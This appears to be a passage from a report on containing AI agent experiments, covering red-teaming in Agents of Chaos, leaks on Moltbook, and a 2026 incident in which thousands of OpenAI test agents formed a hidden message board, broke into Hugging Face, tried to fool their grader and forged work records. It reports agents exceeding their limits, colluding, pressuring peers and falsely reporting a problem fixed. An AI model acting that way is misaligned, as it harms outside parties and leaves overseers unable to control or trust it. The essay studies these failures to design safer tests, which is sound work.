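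Containment means the measures that keep a test's effects inside the test. A simulated fishery hardly needs any, because its agents can only talk to each other and say how many tonnes of fish they will catch. But an agent with a working email account can write to strangers, one with internet access can break into other people's computers, and one that serves a real owner can give away that owner's passwords. An experimenter can replace the email account, the internet access and the owner with imitations, but will then learn less about how the agent handles real ones.

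### Real tools, invented secrets

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two weeks of attacks on agents in a live laboratory, where the tools were real and the private data was made up. The team ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software most Moltbook agents use, and gave them lasting memory, email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run any command on their machines. Twenty researchers then talked to the agents. Some asked ordinary favours, while others impersonated the agents' owners or planted malicious instructions.

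Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. According to Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, the personal data on these machines was simulated, so leaking it exposed nobody.

The summary *AI Agents Given Real System Access Failed Spectacularly* reports that the agents obeyed people who were not their owners, leaked sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe habits to other agents. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes an agent that responded to this request by wrecking its own mail program and reporting the problem fixed. On the project's website, Shapira (2026) counts ten vulnerabilities and six kinds of safe behaviour.

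These counts don't show how often such agents fail, because the researchers were looking for failures. The agents were also instructed to help any researcher who asked, which makes them more likely to obey strangers. Still, the study found serious failures without needing real victims. Its containment was probably weakest at email, since a message can leave an isolated machine and reach someone who never agreed to take part.

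### What leaked from Moltbook

Moltbook's agents had real owners with real accounts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the firm's researchers, browsing as ordinary visitors, found within minutes that they could read and change the site's entire database. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The database held login keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. One table listed 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. Some of these people may never have had an agent on the site.

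The power to change posts was more dangerous than the leak. An attacker could have put harmful instructions in a popular post for thousands of agents to read, many of them with access to their owners' files. Wiz confirmed the problem by rewriting one live post. It could not restore the original because Moltbook had since blocked write access, so even a careful security check changed the site. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz points out that the exposure casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from that period, which many studies of the site use as data.

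Agents also gave away secrets without any break-in. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and masked 13,373 items that looked like private data. More than half were cryptocurrency addresses, which people often publish to receive payments. The rest included 2,176 email addresses, 140 apparent passwords, 48 apparent keys to online services and 7 apparent seed phrases. A seed phrase is a list of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet, so anyone who reads it can empty the wallet.

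The search matched patterns, so it would also have caught a made-up password in a post about security. Zhang and colleagues found 572 matches for keys in a smaller collection of posts and comments, presumably because they searched for more patterns. They also found 6,128 references to agents' private instructions. One agent accounted for over 8,000 of their 25,376 matches of all kinds, and they suspect that some owners run tools that try to extract secrets from other agents. Neither count shows how many of the keys worked, and testing them would mean breaking into someone's account.

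### Training on Moltbook text

Text from an open network can also end up in the training data of later models. To test the effect, Brach and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on their collection of posts, then gave it TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. With the strongest training, the share of correct answers fell from 36.6% to 18.7%.

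The researchers also trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts, with the same settings. Without that comparison, the result for agents' writing would look like evidence that it makes models less truthful.

| Strength of training | After Moltbook posts | After Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Low | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| Medium | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| High | 0.187 | 0.214 |

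With the strongest training, Reddit posts produced a fall of 0.152, about 85% of the 0.179 fall from Moltbook posts. With the weakest training, Reddit posts did more harm than Moltbook posts. Most of the damage therefore can't come from anything peculiar to AI agents, and the experiment shows no clear extra effect from them.

Brach and colleagues attribute the decline to social media text in general. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they did not train the model on other text, such as encyclopaedia articles. Any additional training on raw text might cause a decline in a model that has already learned to answer questions carefully. The two collections also have the same number of posts but may differ in number of words.

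The team also asked another language model to rate the trained models' answers for alignment, on a scale up to 100. The original model scored 93. After medium training, the model trained on Moltbook text scored 80 and the one trained on Reddit text scored 75, with margins of error of 15 points or more. After the strongest training, the scores were 93 for Moltbook and 87 for Reddit. By this measure too, Moltbook text was about as bad as Reddit text in this experiment. The results come from one base model and one judge, and they don't show that Moltbook text is safe to train on.

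### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test that was supposed to be isolated led to a break-in at another company. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to have no contact with one another. To measure the most the models could do, it left out the safeguards used in its public products, which also made the test more dangerous than ordinary use.

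METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that one agent had set up an unsanctioned message board on a shared internal service, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

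Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the hacking the test required. But they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained a code, so they looked for ways to fool it.

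METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, but it also reports that most of them already had the right code. OpenAI's version of the grader never made the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Knowing they were being tested didn't make the agents behave better, and their attack did real damage. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway.

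OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the hacking test and an earlier message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
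| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, later rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack |

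### What planned tests had missed

Researchers put the agents together on purpose in the planned experiments on games and simulated towns, but here agents that were supposed to work alone formed a population on their own. A safety check that treated them as thousands of separate tests would have missed the main danger.

The agents on the message board also cooperated more than results from games would suggest. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, o3 appeared to withhold information even though it had nothing to lose by sharing it. Agents on the message board instead took on experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. Some looked for agents that had little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. METR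 thinks the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time.

This group would have scored high on a measure of cooperation. The models had learned to work together in official multi-agent training, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when they generalised from that. Training agents to help each other can therefore make a group more dangerous if they do not also learn when to refuse.

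Goals spread quickly too. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. One agent paused because the attack was outside its instructions, then continued when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Researchers found little lasting influence between agents on Moltbook, but those agents rarely had a problem in common. Many agents on the message board were stuck in the same way and could gain from one another's work. Weak influence on a forum is therefore poor evidence of how much agents influence one another when they share a difficult task.

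Some agents refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, another rejected the idea. These refusals did not stop the wider attack.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records of agents' work, or roughly 7%. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated grader rather than people, but METR can't rule out that it missed better forgeries. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the records its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use different records.

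Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compares the case with typical cheating from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open a forbidden answer file. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judges it more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover. This is her personal estimate, with no calculation behind it. She also notes that the agents made little effort to hide from people.

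The case was an accident and had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from the impossible tasks, the message board or the training of the main model. METR could not run that model itself. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on its questions and what to leave out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Even this limited investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, nearly 700 times the cost of the 116 simulated forum runs.

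### What a responsible test would need

A responsible test needs isolation that someone has tried to break. OpenAI had tested its isolation before July, but agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A large population makes escape more likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and 20,000 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can tell the others.

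Experimenters therefore have to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, unless communication is part of the test. Shared services need particular attention, because in OpenAI's case the messages and the internet access both went through one. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers and continual automated attacks on them, because later changes can open new gaps. If a test needs only a fixed set of tools, experimenters could copy all of them to a machine with no outside connection. They would also have to recheck the isolation for every new base model, because barriers that hold a weak model may not hold a stronger one.

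Consent is easy to obtain from people who knowingly join a study, such as the twenty researchers in *Agents of Chaos*. But an owner who signs up an agent on Moltbook has not agreed to every experiment a stranger might run on it. Even a trial that only posts warnings under a random half of requests for secret keys raises a problem, because the researcher watches the other half go without warnings while real keys may be at risk. A better trial would recruit owners who agree to take part and give their agents dummy keys.

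A consent form can't cover outsiders like Hugging Face, which did not know it was part of a test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had already had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. If experimenters can't keep a test away from people who have not agreed to it, they should use imitation targets or not run it.

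Someone also needs the authority to stop the test, and a rule for when to use it. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may work less well on an unfamiliar one.

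Stopping a population takes more than ending one agent's run. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the first message board, but agents built another within days. The model behind most of them had trained while the first board existed, so wiping the board did not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI later locked away that model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Moltbook's operator can shut down the site, but the agents and their saved memories remain on their owners' machines. A trial there would need owners who can switch their agents off and restore earlier copies of their memory files. Agents should also have a safe way to stop, such as reporting that a task is impossible without being penalized.

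The experimenter also has to control the data, starting with records that the agents cannot change. These should be complete enough for outsiders to investigate an accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants such an investigation to establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded and whether their training had reinforced the behaviour.

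Publishing the data lets others check the results but can spread the harm. Brach and colleagues masked apparent secrets before releasing their collection, but kept the original post and author identifiers, which may let a reader find the unmasked post if it is still online. The researchers warn that they can't guarantee the release is anonymous. They promise to act on removal requests within 30 days, but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. Sensitive records are safer with a restricted group of researchers. Any public release should carry a clear label so that developers can keep it out of training data, though someone who wants to train a deceptive model could still use it.
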